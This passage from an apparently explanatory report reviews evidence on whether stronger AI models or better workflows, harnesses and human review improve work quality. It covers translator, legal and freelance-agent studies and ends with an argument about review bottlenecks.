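| Weaker models | about 4.3 | 3.3–3.7 |
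| Strongest models | about 4.3 | 5–6 |

A stronger model improved quality by about two points when the AI worked alone, but by no measurable amount when people worked with it. The better workflow also depended on the model, since people improved the weaker models' answers and made the strongest models' answers worse, as the residual-error formula predicts.

These results call for caution. Only about 40 of the 500 participants used each of the 13 models, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement in quality. Participants worked for a fixed fee with a possible bonus and did not answer to a client. The comparison with AI alone covers only self-contained tasks, where the instructions included all the necessary information, which is rarely true of work for clients.

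Stronger models do improve people's work in some professions. In an earlier paper, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) assigned each of 300 professional translators one of 13 models or no AI. Translators worked 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations when their model had been trained with ten times as much computing power. Lower-skilled translators gained four times as much as higher-skilled ones. Translators can immediately check each sentence against the original, which may make it easier to recognise a good draft and leave it alone, though neither experiment tested this explanation.

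*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which law students did legal tasks without AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a legal tool that retrieves sources before it answers. Both tools improved the students' work and made them more productive. o1-preview deepened their analysis but led to some invented material, while students with Vincent AI invented about as little as those without AI. These results are consistent with stronger reasoning helping analysis and retrieval helping accuracy, but the experiment can't separate the two effects because the tools differed in both model and design.

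### From 2.5% to 41.3% of freelance projects

The most dramatic evidence that model strength matters comes from the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counts a project as a success if the agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent initially succeeded on 2.5% of projects. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported that the model scored 41.3%, compared with about 21% for its earlier Claude Opus 5.5.

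That is a rise of almost 39 points in 13 months. None of the experiments with guidance or training produced a comparable gain, although they measured different things. Developers also improve the software around a model, so some of the rise may come from better design of the agent, but none of it required firms to reorganise their staff.

A stronger model can make a new design worth trying. When agents' success rate on the index was 2.5%, checking their work would hardly have been worthwhile, but at 41% a firm can seriously consider having agents attempt whole projects and people check the results. That rate doesn't mean a firm could hand over its work, because someone has to find out which projects succeeded. The index also measures agents working by themselves, so it doesn't show how much better a professional would do with one.

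### Experiments that vary the model and the work around it

Experiments that vary both the workflow and the model usually involve software alone. In these tests, the workflow is the scaffold (or harness), the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and sets the order of its steps. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) notes that researchers seldom measure directly how much of an agent's improvement comes from the model and how much from the scaffold.

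*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives results for two models in two harnesses. One harness, SWE-Agent, was built for coding, and the other for general tasks.

| | SWE-Agent | General harness | Gain from SWE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 34% | +34 points |
| GPT-5 (medium setting) | 46% | 12% | +34 points |
| Gain from Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +22 points | +22 points | |

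Here the harness mattered more than the model, and neither effect depended on the other. But the comparison used two leading models from the same year in two very different harnesses.

When the models differ more in strength, the result reverses, and the model matters more than the harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent research, collects scores on a set of software problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, solved between 33.6% and 53.6% of them, depending on the harness. Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, from 2025, solved between 73.2% and 77.6%. The older model's best score was about 20 points below the newer models' lowest. The scores come from separate tests that may have differed in other ways, but the gap is large.

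In the same figures, the difference between harnesses shrank from 20 points to about 4 as the models improved. Other recent results suggest that harnesses can matter less than they did. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that its model performed consistently across eight configurations. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models in three harnesses on 642 coding tasks and found that the harness mainly affected cost. Kimi K3 used twice as much text per solved task in one harness as in another, while GLM-5.3 used about the same amount in all three.

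The best controlled test doesn't fit this trend. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with each of three scaffolds on a set of questions for AI assistants. Changing the scaffold moved one model's accuracy by up to 28 points. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, and this held in one analysis of the easier questions. On the harder ones, Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model tested, gained the most from structured scaffolds. A team of agents outperformed a simpler scaffold only with Anthropic's models, so a firm can't assume that a design that works with one supplier's model will work with another's.

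The choice of harness can change which model looks best. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study of 66 combinations in which the ranking of models reversed from one harness to another. A firm that picks a model from a public leaderboard may therefore pick the wrong one for its own software.

People's prompting habits can affect results as a harness does. In the experiment behind *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), people wrote prompts for either DALL-E 2 or the more capable DALL-E 3, and the researchers ran both sets of prompts on both image generators. Prompts written for DALL-E 2 produced better images on DALL-E 3, but prompts written for DALL-E 3 produced even better ones, and this extra gain made up a substantial share of the total improvement. The DALL-E 3 prompts had much less effect on DALL-E 2, so, as in the invented example, the better way of working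 helped more with the better model.

The table compares what the main studies changed and what they measured. Only the startup experiment measured results for whole firms, and no study followed real professional judgments long enough to show whether those judgments were right.

| Study | What differed | What stayed the same | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, Kim and Koning | Knowledge of how other firms use AI | Models, credits and technical training | Firm results |
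| Dillon and colleagues | Access to Copilot | Most of the surrounding work | Speed and use of time |
| Analysis Group | Guidance and training | The type of task and access to AI | Speed and quality, with no figures yet |
| Ma and colleagues | The interface, including one without AI | The case | Completeness and effort |
| Farach and colleagues | How pairs had to work | Access to Copilot | Quality and number of documents |
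| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | Access to GPT-4, and training | The tasks and the version of GPT-4 | Speed and quality |
| Merali (2025) and Merali (2024) | The model | The tasks | Speed and quality |
| Remote Labor Index | The model, and possibly its harness | The standard for success | Quality |
| *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* | The model and the scaffold | The questions | Accuracy |

### Will stronger models make workflow design unnecessary?

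One could argue that elaborate workflows waste firms' time, because next year's model will do well without them. The argument is strongest for steps that exist only to make up for a model's weaknesses. For example, a model that reliably summarised 300 pages of board minutes in one go would make the separate stages of the FRC's hypothetical tool unnecessary. The shrinking gap between harnesses suggests this is already happening in coding.

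The argument is weaker for decisions about who sees which evidence, who checks the work and who signs it. A stronger model can't use a fact that nobody gave it, and it can't take over an audit partner's legal responsibility. More capable models don't necessarily organise themselves better, either. In Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis task, the most capable model had the largest drop in safety when it worked in a team.

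Defenders of workflow design reply that better models move the bottleneck to review and coordination. Suppose an audit memo takes ten hours: six to draft, two to review, and two to reach agreement with colleagues and the client. A model that halves the drafting time reduces the total to seven hours. Even a model that drafts instantly would leave four hours of work, and review would take half of that time, up from a fifth of the original total.

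Some evidence supports this shift. At the software company where He and colleagues studied 802 developers, each reviewer's load doubled. Busy analysts' forecasts got worse after FactSet's AI gave them more material to weigh. Copilot saved time on email, which people handle alone, but not in meetings. These studies don't show that the bottleneck is permanent, though. AI can also check drafts, compare versions and prepare for meetings, so a stronger model might shorten the remaining four hours too.

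In Merali's experiment, people limited the quality of the work because they made the strongest models' answers worse. Removing people would have raised the grades, but a professional firm often can't do that. It could instead let staff change a draft only when they can point to evidence, or require two people to agree on each change. Nobody has tested these rules on Merali's tasks. But a firm that bought the strongest model and let its staff edit freely might get faster work of the same quality.

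Better models and better review can also substitute for each other. Suppose a firm gives 100 projects to an agent that does 41 of them well. A reviewer accepts 90% of the good work and 20% of the bad.

| | Good work accepted | Bad work accepted | Share of accepted work that is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent succeeds on 41 projects | about 37 | about 12 | 24% |
| Agent succeeds on 80 projects | 72 | 4 | 5% |
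| Agent succeeds on 41, reviewer accepts only 5% of bad work | about 37 | about 3 | 7% |

A much better agent would make the accepted work about as reliable as a much stricter reviewer would, and it would also deliver almost twice as much of it. The firm can make its review stricter now but may have to wait for a better agent. With both changes, it would accept 72 good projects and one bad one.

Merali's results suggest that a workflow that suits one model can limit the next. Firms should therefore reconsider the workflow when they replace the model, not just check that the new model works in the old one. When a firm reruns its test cases on a model update, it could also try a second workflow on the same cases. For work done without human involvement, such as extracting pay data from company filings, this takes little more than computing time. Where people review the output, the firm needs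 different reviewers for each workflow, because someone who has already judged a case can't judge it afresh.
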